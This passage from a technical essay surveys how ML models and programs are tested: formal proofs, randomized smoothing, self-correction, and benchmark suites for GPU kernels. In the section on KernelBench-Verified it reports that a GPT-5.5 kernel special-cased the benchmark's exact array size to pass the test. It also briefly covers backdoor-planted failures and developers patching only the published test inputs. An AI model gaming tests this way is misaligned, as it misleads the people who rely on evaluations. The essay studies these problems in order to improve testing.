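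The network in the proof also differs from the network in use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers called sound are sound only for an ideal network with exact arithmetic. A proof about that ideal network doesn't rule out failures caused by rounding. Real hardware rounds after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1.

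The competition ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples made a network fail on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the problem's conditions exactly, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. They acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which tool is right.

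### Machine-checked proofs for software

Proof also handles the equality checks that make ordinary software fail at isolated inputs. If a program crashes when $x = 0.5$, the prover has to treat $x = 0.5$ as a separate case and show that it can't occur. This attempt fails and exposes the bug, however improbable the input is.

Until recently, formally verifying a program of useful size took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing: running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes.

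OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that a project converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, and that Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure. There are more than $10^{150{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs. The proofs are about 180 million lines long, written for Rocq, a program that checks each step. Nobody could read that much, but readers who trust the checker don't have to trust Claude's reasoning.

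The work also used proofs to find hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Fuzzing missed them even though it chooses inputs more cleverly than uniform sampling does.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers only 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. Code that the tests never call isn't covered. The proofs show that a program exits normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't generally show that its output is right, so a library that returned a wrong number at 0.5 could pass. Anthropic's results also cover only single-threaded test programs.

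Finally, the proofs describe a mathematical model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, while most desktop computers and servers use x86 chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a step towards closing this gap, a machine-checked proof that covers a complete Linux process running a 64-bit x86 program. The proof applies to the compiled program, so it doesn't assume that the compiler is free of bugs. But it still relies on a model of the chip, and the real chip may differ from the model. For example, a valid proof that assumed correct division would not have protected anyone with a faulty Pentium in 1994.

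Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They welcome AI-written proofs as a way to find bugs, and cite a case in which a few short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes in one of Anthropic's own products. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is stating what the program should do and which assumptions are safe. If a tester's specification doesn't require the right answer at 0.5, a valid proof won't establish that the answer there is right.

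### Averaging over random noise

Smoothing leaves the failure in the model and prevents it from affecting the answer. Let $f$ be a classifier and $\delta$ random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give for a noisy copy of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr[f(x+\delta) = c].$$

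If $f$ fails only on a null set, smoothing removes the failure completely. To prove this, let $f^*$ be a repaired version of $f$ that differs from it only on a set $N$ of zero volume, and let $\gamma$ be the density of the noise. For every input $x$,

$$\Pr[f(x+\delta) \ne f^*(x+\delta)] \le \Pr[x + \delta \in N] = \int_N \gamma(z - x)\,dz = 0.$$

Each class therefore gets the same probability from $f$ as from $f^*$, so the two smoothed classifiers agree at every input, including those in $N$. A user who enters exactly 0.5 gets the answer for nearby numbers such as 0.4997 and 0.5012. Because samples from a smooth distribution never land in $N$, random tests miss the failures there, and smoothing protects the user from them.

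Smoothing can also remove failures with positive volume, as long as the noise lands in them rarely enough. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues showed how to turn this into a guarantee. Suppose $f$ returns class $A$ for a share $p_A > 1/2$ of noisy copies of $x$. Then $g$ returns $A$ at every point closer to $x$ than the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The derivation uses the half-space from the discussion of errors in noise. Among all sets that contain a share $p_A$ of the noise around $x$, a half-space loses probability fastest when we move $x$ directly away from it. After a move of length $r$, its share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Any other set keeps at least as much, so $A$ still wins the vote. With $p_A = 99\%$, the radius is $2.33\sigma$. If we also know that the runner-up class has share $p_B$,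 the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, which can be larger.

Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so the user must estimate it by running $f$ on many noisy copies of the input. If $f$ returns $A$ for all of 10,000 copies, the 95% lower limit for $p_A$ is 99.97%, and the certified radius is $3.43\sigma$. Doubling that radius would take about 900 billion copies, all giving $A$. The guarantee holds for every point within the radius, but with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

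### What smoothing costs

Smoothing requires many runs of $f$, and $f$ also has to be accurate on very noisy inputs. For a small colour image with $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a typical length of 5.5, about 16 times the radius that 10,000 copies can certify.

Smoothing can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, describe data spread evenly over two discs of radius 1, centred at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. The classifier $f$ answers "left" inside the left disc and "right" everywhere else, so it classifies all the data correctly. With noise added, the left disc's centre stays inside the disc with probability $1 - e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$, which is only 39% for $\sigma = 1$. Every other point in the disc is less likely to stay inside. The smoothed classifier therefore answers "right" everywhere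 and is wrong on half the data.

The noisy copies that land in the empty space around the discs outvote those that land on the data. Głuch and Urbanke construct a problem in which giving weight only to noisy copies that resemble real data still turns an error rate that shrinks exponentially with the dimension into a constant one. They propose instead dividing the space into cells smaller than the gap between the classes, and taking a majority vote of $f$'s predictions on the data points in each cell. Each cell then contains only one class, so the vote is wrong only if $f$ misclassifies at least half of the cell's data. The new error rate is therefore at most twice the old one. This method requires unlabelled data and a known gap between the classes.

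Smoothing does not remove wide failures. If $f$ gives the same wrong answer on most noisy copies of $x$, then $g$ gives that answer at $x$, and the certified radius only guarantees that nearby inputs get the same answer. For example, if $f$ gives the same wrong answer throughout an interval of length 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, nearly all noisy copies of the midpoint stay inside the interval, and the procedure certifies the wrong answer.

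In one dimension, random tests easily find a failure that wide. In many dimensions, a failure can be too wide for smoothing to remove but too small for random tests to find. One example is a ball of failures with radius 6 around a small colour image. Adding noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to that image almost never gives a point outside the ball, so smoothing does not remove the failure at the centre. Yet the ball fills at most about $10^{-1075}$ of the cube of all images.

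Goldwasser and colleagues consider smoothing as a defence against planted failures. Smoothing can work if the defender knows how far a triggering input may be from an ordinary one. They warn that it gives no absolute protection if the attacker knows which noise to expect.

Noise distributions over text have no density, but a similar argument works. Suppose a model fails on a single prompt, and the user takes a vote over the model's answers to randomly altered versions of each prompt. The failure affects the vote only in proportion to the probability of drawing the failing prompt. If the alterations leave a prompt unchanged 10% of the time, then when a user enters the failing prompt, the failure accounts for at most 10% of the votes. It is difficult, however, to alter a prompt at random without changing the right answer.

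### Self-correction

For some functions, we know exactly how the right answer changes when we shift the input, so we can work out the answer for the original input from the answer for the shifted one. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used this around 1990 to correct unreliable programs.

Let $F$ be a linear function on the whole numbers from 0 to $M - 1$, with addition that wraps around at $M$, such as $F(x) = 7x \bmod M$. Linearity means that $F(x + r) = F(x) + F(r)$. A program $f$ is supposed to compute $F$ but is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. To find $F(x)$, draw $r$ uniformly at random and compute

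$$f(x + r) - f(r).$$

Whatever $x$ is, both $r$ and $x + r$ are uniformly distributed, so each call is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most $2\varepsilon$. When both calls are correct, the result is $F(x + r) - F(r) = F(x)$. An average accuracy of 99% becomes an accuracy of at least 98% at every input, including those on which $f$ always fails.

Repeating the procedure with new values of $r$ and taking the most common result reduces the error further. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the most common of 11 results is wrong with probability below 3 in 100 million. This works as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one quarter, because each result is then more likely to be right than wrong.

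Suppose $M = 2^{32}$ and the program fails at only one non-zero input $x_0$. If a user asks for $F(x_0)$, only two of the 4.3 billion possible values of $r$ can cause an error: $r = 0$, which leads back to $x_0$, and $r = x_0$. The failure probability at $x_0$ falls from 100% to about 5 in 10 billion. The same procedure works for numbers between 0 and 1 that wrap around at 1. If the failure set there has length zero, then for every input $x$, both $r$ and $x + r$ avoid it with probability one, and the corrected answer is right.

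Multiplication by a fixed number is linear, so the idea applies to $35 \times 43$, which Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got wrong. With a random shift of $r = 20$, a user would ask the model for $55 \times 43 = 2{,}365$ and $20 \times 43 = 860$, then have ordinary software subtract them to get 1,505. The guarantee depends on the model having a low error rate on the products that random shifts generate, and a random test can measure that rate.

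Unlike smoothing, self-correction doesn't blur the answer, but it needs an exact rule that relates the answers for different inputs. Such rules exist for linear functions and, with more calls to the program, for polynomials of low degree. For a question such as whether an email is spam, nobody knows how to add a random $r$ and subtract its effect from the answer. If a program computes the wrong linear function, such as $8x$ instead of $7x$, self-correction will return $8x$, though a random test would expose the mistake almost immediately.

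## Test suites that combine random draws with chosen inputs

Proof, smoothing and self-correction offer little help for a spam filter and many other models, so the tester has to rely on test inputs. The tester can use random draws to estimate how often the model fails under some distribution, and chosen inputs to check cases that have zero probability under that distribution.

### A suite in three parts

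Lebesgue's decomposition suggests a plan for such a suite:

$$T = a\,P + b\,S + c\sum_j w_j\,\delta_{x_j}, \qquad a + b + c = 1.$$

Here $P$ is a smooth distribution, $S$ is a distribution on thin sets, and the $x_j$ are single inputs that the tester picks, with weights $w_j$ that add up to one. The shares $a$, $b$ and $c$ describe how the tester divides the test cases among these three sources, and they don't have to match real use.

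For the program that reports which of two numbers is larger, $P$ could draw pairs uniformly from the unit square. $S$ could draw one random number $t$ and test the tie $(t,t)$, or set one number to a limit, as in $(0,t)$ and $(t,1)$. The single inputs could include $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ and the input form's default pair.

Random draws from the smooth part estimate the ordinary failure rate, and they can reveal unsuspected failures that occupy enough volume. A thin set is worth testing when real inputs often satisfy some condition exactly, such as two prices being equal, but the tester can't predict the values. It is also worth testing when all real inputs lie on a surface. A point mass makes sense when the tester has a reason to care about one exact input.

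| Where to place points | Reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults | Many users never change them | The preset value in a form |
| Zeros, empty and missing inputs | Software often stores a missing value this way | An empty message |
| Limits | Off-by-one mistakes and overflow occur there | The longest permitted text, and one character more |
| Ties | Comparisons may mishandle equality | Two identical exam marks |
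| Rare tokens | The model may have hardly trained on them | Known glitch tokens |
| Prompts that recur exactly | Each has positive weight in real use | The most frequent prompts in a log |
| Past incidents | A repair may be incomplete, and publicity attracts more users | The division 4195835/3145727 |

For text, where every distribution consists of point masses, a broad sample of real prompts can replace $P$, and templates filled with random content can replace $S$.

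Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, traces the advice to test limits to a 1979 textbook by Glenford Myers, who taught that mistakes are densest at the boundaries between kinds of input. Sarkar's boundary sizes for arrays are 1, prime numbers, and numbers one above or below a power of two. The boundary values include zero, the smallest and largest numbers the computer can store, infinity, and NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result.

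### Planted faults in GPU kernels

The most detailed evidence for combining random and chosen inputs comes from tests of GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. KernelBench, a benchmark for language models that write such kernels, compares each kernel's output $\hat f$ with a reference output $f$ on five random inputs. The inputs are typically arrays of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A kernel passes if every entry satisfies

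$$|\hat f - f| \le 0.01 + 0.01\,|f|.$$

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested this check by mutation analysis, which plants small faults in correct programs and counts how many a test catches. They took correct kernels for 188 KernelBench problems and applied fixed rewriting rules, such as changing a plus to a minus or skipping the last step of a loop. This gave 10,303 altered kernels, of which 8,253 compiled and differed from the original and from each other. For 7,384 of these, they found at least one input on which the altered kernel failed and the correct one passed. They left out the rest, because a change that no valid input exposes may not be a fault.

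The five official inputs missed 1,248 of the 7,384 faults, or 16.9%. The table covers the 7,362 faults that Du and colleagues break down by family. The number missed is calculated from the percentages.

| Fault family | Example | Faults | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Plus instead of minus | 3,349 | 291 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Rows and columns swapped | 749 | 108 | 14.4% |
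| Semantic | Ties broken the wrong way | 858 | 128 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Last block of data skipped | 1,735 | 397 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Threads don't wait for each other | 400 | 111 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Result stored with too few digits | 271 | 213 | 78.6% |

Precision faults escape most often, but boundary faults account for the most misses, almost a third of the total.

These percentages depend on the rewriting rules, so they don't measure how many real kernels are wrong. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) examined 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's random tests. They used a solver to search for any input that would make a kernel and its reference disagree at selected output positions. They found faults in 600 kernels, or 8.6%, and showed that 1,646 were correct at every output position.

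### Range, shape and tolerance

The official inputs miss faults for three separate reasons, and drawing more inputs of the same kind fixes none of them.

The test distribution is too narrow to catch a missing ReLU, because its support contains no negative inputs and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. Ties are within the support but rare. In one planted fault, a kernel that should return the first position of the largest entry returns the last position if two entries tie. The rule list describes this fault as having measure zero under random inputs, but on a computer the probability is slightly positive. If random numbers take $2^{24}$ evenly spaced values, the largest of 4,096 entries is tied about once in 8,000 arrays.

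The benchmark fixes the shape of the arrays, so its distribution over sizes is a point mass, and any fault that appears only at other sizes has weight zero. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with softmax, which turns numbers $x_i$ into shares $e^{x_i}/\sum_j e^{x_j}$. A kernel that works on blocks of four has to fill one empty slot when it receives three numbers. It should use $-\infty$, which adds nothing to the sum. If it uses 0, it adds $e^0 = 1$, and the input $(0,0,0)$ gives shares of 1/4 instead of 1/3. At a width of 256 there are no empty slots, so the kernel is correct.

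One KernelBench problem has a tolerance too loose to catch a kernel that always returns zeros. The problem applies softmax to 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025, but the check accepts errors of up to 0.01. A stricter tolerance would catch this kernel, and so would a better input. If one of the numbers is 30 and the others are below 1, the output for the 30 is almost 1, so a kernel that returns zero there fails the check.

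A benchmark's input range and error tolerance can together hide a serious bug. Biberstein and colleagues describe a kernel that should add 64 numbers but adds only 32. The next step applies GELU, a function that is nearly zero for very negative inputs. On the benchmark's random inputs, both the half sum and the full sum are so negative that GELU gives almost the same result for each. The error would exceed the tolerance only if the half sum rose above about $-2.7$. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, it never rose above $-3.7$. The failure set has positive volume, and a tester who chooses sufficiently positive inputs will hit it on the first try.

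### Two inputs per problem

Du and colleagues recorded which faults each input caught. A language model had written some of the inputs to target particular families. They then selected inputs greedily, starting with the one that caught the most faults and repeatedly adding the one that caught the most of the remaining faults.

| Inputs per problem | Share of all faults caught | Share of held-out faults caught |
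|---|---|---|
| 5 official random inputs | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 selected | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 selected | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 selected | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 selected | 100.0% | 96.6% |

The middle column overstates performance because the same faults were used to select and score the inputs. It also counts only faults that some input in the collection could catch, so 100% was always possible. The last column uses half of each problem's faults to select inputs and the other half to score them. Two inputs still caught 94.8%. But the held-out faults came from the same rewriting rules and problems, so this doesn't show how well the inputs would catch a new kind of mistake.

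The best pair was usually one ordinary random array and one targeted input. Ordinary random arrays caught 90 faults that no other input caught, so a suite made only of targeted inputs would miss them. A targeted input is often mostly zeros with one large value, and a kernel that reads the wrong position usually reads another zero, which leaves its answer unchanged. In a random array, nearly every wrong position holds a different value, so the same mistake usually changes the answer.

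Sarkar's planted faults show the same thing for sizes. Tests detect the softmax fault at width 3 but not at width 256. But a matrix multiplication that keeps only the last term of each sum is correct when the sum has just one term, so a test at the smallest size misses that fault.

### Inputs that are too harsh

Extreme inputs don't always make a better test, because they can cause a correct kernel to fail. Two correct kernels that add numbers in a different order get slightly different results because of rounding. If large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the rounding errors can be big compared with the answer. Du and colleagues found that a correct kernel that summed 4,096 terms failed the check when they multiplied inputs of mixed sign by 300. Much larger inputs were safe if they all had the same sign, since the permitted error grows with the size of the answer.

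They also rebuilt a random generator described in one of Sarkar's papers, which draws inputs with magnitudes spread over six powers of ten. Tests using those inputs rejected correct kernels 107 times. Sarkar reported no false alarms on 15 correct kernels, so the reconstruction may be responsible for some of these rejections.

Sarkar's own comparison of input types, which ran 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels eight times each, produced a different kind of false alarm.

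| Inputs | Runs of faulty kernels flagged | Runs of correct kernels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regular sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small boundary sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 5% of values zero, infinite or NaN | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, extreme values | 99% | 94% |

When extreme values are used, a flag is only 1.05 times as likely for a faulty kernel as for a correct one, so it barely helps a tester tell the two apart, even though extreme values have the best result in the middle column. This happened because the check treated every NaN in the output as an error, even when NaN was the right answer. Sarkar recommends using boundary sizes to decide whether a kernel passes, and extreme values only for further investigation until somebody corrects the check. The sample is small, and Sarkar planted the faults by hand, so the ranking may change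 for other programs.

Running each chosen input on a trusted implementation first would have exposed the problem in both studies. If the trusted implementation fails on an input, the tester has to discard that input or correct the marking rule.

### Four versions of the same input

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the benchmark more simply, by running each kernel on the official input and on copies multiplied by 3, 0.01 and $-1$, and by reducing both tolerances from 0.01 to 0.001. Du and colleagues found that these changes raise the detection rate for planted faults by 8.5 percentage points, 4.0 from the new inputs and 4.5 from the tighter tolerances.

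The negative copy exposed a shortcut in a ReLU kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The kernel checked whether the array had exactly the benchmark's size, 4,096 by 393,216, and if so returned the input unchanged. This was correct for positive numbers and 374 times as fast as the standard program. The kernel computed ReLU properly at every other size, so testing many other sizes would not have revealed the failure, which requires both the official size and negative values.

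Zhang and colleagues keep the sizes fixed on purpose. Programmers often write kernels for one size to make them faster, and the benchmark allows this. The tests therefore can't find failures that appear only at other sizes. Such failures count as faults in a library function, but not in a kernel meant for a single known size.

Some faults pass all four versions. One problem asks for the average of $\max(0, 1 - p\,t)$ over a 32,768 by 32,768 table of random predictions $p$, where each column has a target $t$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A kernel by the model Kimi K2.6 used the row's target instead of the column's. On random data the two averages are almost equal, and multiplying the data by a constant doesn't separate them. They do differ on a structured input where half the targets are $+1$, and each column is filled with ones if its target is $+1$ and with zeros if it is $-1$. The right answer is then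 0.5, and the faulty kernel returns 1.

### Random testing against partition testing

Software testers have argued since the 1980s about whether to choose inputs or draw them at random. In partition testing, the tester divides the input space into parts and runs at least one test in each. In *An Evaluation of Random Testing* (1984), Duran and Ntafos found in simulations that random testing could often be more cost-effective than partition testing. In *Partition testing does not inspire confidence* (1988), Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partitions help only when the tester bases them narrowly on expected faults and failure is likely within them.

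A short calculation shows why. Let part $i$ have probability $p_i$ and failure rate $\theta_i$, and let the tester run $n_i$ of the $n$ tests there. The chance of missing every failure is

$$\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n_i} \quad\text{with partitions, and}\quad \Big(1-\sum_i p_i\theta_i\Big)^n \quad\text{without.}$$

Suppose the model fails on 2% of one half of the inputs and never on the other half. A hundred random tests miss the problem with probability $0.99^{100} = 36.6\%$. Running exactly fifty tests in each half barely lowers that probability, to $0.98^{50} = 36.4\%$. If the tester runs 90 of the tests in the half without failures, the chance of a miss rises to 82%.

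Now suppose the failures still make up 1% of all inputs, but every input in one small region fails and the tester suspects that region. A single test there is certain to find the problem.

Proportional sampling, which sets $n_i = n\,p_i$, is never worse than random testing, as *PSALM* (2025) recounts. The proof takes one line, because a weighted geometric mean can't exceed the arithmetic mean with the same weights:

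$$\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{p_i} \le \sum_i p_i(1-\theta_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i\theta_i.$$

Raising both sides to the power $n$ gives the result. But a null set has $p_i = 0$, so proportional sampling assigns it no tests. A tester who includes the input 0.5 must therefore depart from proportionality and lose this guarantee. If the suspicion about 0.5 is wrong, only one test is wasted.

*STADS* (2018) notes that several later authors worked out conditions under which partition testing is generally more effective than random testing, and *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate finding at least one failure from estimating the failure rate in use. The calculation above concerns the chance of finding at least one failure. To estimate the rate, the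 tester needs random draws, or at least known weights for the parts.

### Reporting 10,000 random cases and 50 chosen ones

Suppose a tester can run 10,000 random cases on the program that compares two numbers. If all 10,000 come from the smooth distribution and pass, the 95% upper bound on the program's failure rate over that distribution is 0.030%. If the tester uses 1,000 of them for random ties instead and every case passes, the bound from the other 9,000 rises only to 0.033%. The 1,000 ties give a separate bound of 0.3% on the failure rate for ties, which the smooth draws don't test.

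The table shows what three faulty programs would typically score. Five of the 50 chosen inputs are ties.

| Program | Smooth cases failed | Ties failed | Chosen inputs failed | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails on one chosen input | 0 of 9,000 | 0 of 1,000 | 1 of 50 | 99.99% |
| B: crashes on every tie | 0 of 9,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 5 of 50 | 90.00% |
| C: fails on 1% of pairs at random | 90 of 9,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0 of 50 | 99.00% |

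If the input Program A fails on is the default and 1% of users send it, A fails as often in use as C does, even though A's pooled accuracy is almost perfect. Program B's pooled accuracy depends more on the tester's chosen mix of ties and smooth cases than on the program. With 100 ties and 9,900 smooth cases, it would be 98.96%.

In a less reliable model, the effect of one chosen failure on the pooled score is too small to distinguish from sampling error. If a model fails on 3% of random inputs, the standard error from 10,000 cases is 0.17 percentage points, while one chosen failure changes the pooled score by 0.01 percentage points.

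The tester should report results for the random draws and the chosen inputs separately. For each random part, the report should give the distribution, the failure rate and a confidence interval. For the chosen inputs, it should list which ones failed and how serious each failure is. Even if every chosen input passes, the $3/n$ bound on the failure rate doesn't apply, because the tester didn't draw those inputs at random. A release rule can then require every critical input on the list to pass, whatever the average score is.

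There is one sound way to combine the parts. If logs show that the chosen input $x_j$ makes up a share $q_j$ of real use, and $r$ is the failure rate on all other inputs, the overall rate is

$$\Big(1-\sum_j q_j\Big)\,r + \sum_j q_j\,\ell(x_j).$$

For program A, with $r = 0$ and $q = 1\%$, the formula gives 1%. The value of $r$ must come from a distribution that resembles the rest of real use.

If a model samples its output at random, each chosen input has to be run several times. After 30 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on that input's failure probability is 9.5%. With 50 chosen inputs, each bound has to rise to about 21% for all of them to hold together with 95% confidence. Running 50 inputs 30 times each takes 1,500 runs, so it makes sense to do more runs on the inputs where a failure would do the most harm.

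Many published benchmarks give readers much less. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, 36 distinguished levels of harm, and only 34% stated which risks they left out.

### Measuring the gaps between test inputs

A tester can also look for ranges of difficulty in which an existing benchmark has no questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimate each question's difficulty $b$ from the results of many models, assuming that a model of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{-(\theta-b)})$, and then rescale it to between 0 and 1. The empirical measure $\nu$ of a benchmark with $n$ questions has a point mass of weight $1/n$ at each question's rescaled difficulty.

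One of the two numbers computed from $\nu$, the benchmark's distribution of difficulties, is its Wasserstein distance from a target distribution. If the difference between two models' success rates changes gradually with difficulty, a small distance guarantees that the benchmark shows nearly the same difference as the target would. The target is uniform when there is no information about which difficulties matter.

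The other number is the largest gap $G$ between neighbouring difficulties, counting the ends of the scale. If a model improves only on a range of difficulty no wider than $G$, that range may lie entirely inside the gap, in which case the score stays the same however often the tester repeats the benchmark. If the range is wider than $G$, it must contain at least one question, and the tester will detect the improvement with enough repetitions.

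| Benchmark | Questions | Distance from uniform | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| ZebraLogic (logic) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

A benchmark can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. MATH-500 has no large gap, but its questions are unevenly spread, so its average gives some difficulties much more weight than others. AIME24 is closer to uniform, but it has a gap that covers 18% of the difficulty scale, whereas the largest gap would be about 3% if its 30 questions were evenly spaced.

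Sun and colleagues fill a gap in question difficulty by having a language model rewrite existing questions until one falls near the middle of the gap. In eight benchmarks, three new questions reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

These diagnostics can find missing ranges but not missing points, because the largest gap with $n$ questions is always at least $1/(n+1)$, while a failure on one exact input has no width. Difficulty is also only one way in which inputs differ. A benchmark could have questions at every level of difficulty and still contain no empty message, no tie and no negative number. A tester could compute similar gaps for other quantities, such as prompt length or array size, but would first have to think of the right quantity.

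### What the designer didn't think of

Chosen inputs reflect what the designer expects to go wrong. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four language models write 14,320 tests for complex Java functions. Among the tests that ran, the models covered both true and false for yes/no inputs over 93% of the time on average, but they covered missing values in 34.8% of the cases where these were relevant, empty inputs in 38.8% and negative numbers in 23.8%. Shi and colleagues note that human testers are also known to favour ordinary inputs. Of the safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% tested only risks their designers had defined in advance.

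A list of fault families can help in choosing test inputs. Du and colleagues asked a language model to write inputs that would catch 1,154 faults the official inputs had missed. With only a warning that tests may miss subtle bugs, the model caught 42.9% of them. With a description of the fault families and of safe magnitudes, it caught 61.0%, although it also had more attempts. With concrete examples of the faults instead, it caught less than with the description, 57.3%, apparently because it fitted its inputs too closely to the examples. Tests based on past incidents can also be too narrow if they copy only the exact input that failed.

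Chosen inputs can also leak. A developer who trains on them, deliberately or by accident, can get a perfect result without fixing anything else. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, one of which is that developers can run it as often as they like. Keeping the inputs private and limiting the number of runs reduce the risk but also make the benchmark less useful to researchers who want to study the failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers could anticipate their four fixed versions too.

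Even without a leak, a developer may repair only the input on the list. If a model fails at 0.5, a special rule for 0.5 makes the test pass. That rule is a complete repair if the bug is isolated, but if the model also fails at 0.25 and 0.75, those failures remain. Where possible, the tester should replace a fixed point with fresh draws from the family it belongs to. A developer can add a special rule for the tie $(0.3, 0.3)$, but not for a tie whose value the tester draws after the program is finished.

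For inputs that have no obvious family, the tester can publish a random half of the list and keep the rest private. Suppose a model passes all 25 published inputs but fails 7 of the 25 private ones. If publication had made no difference, all seven failures would fall in the private half only about 0.5% of the time. The tester would have good reason to suspect that the developer had fixed the published inputs one by one.
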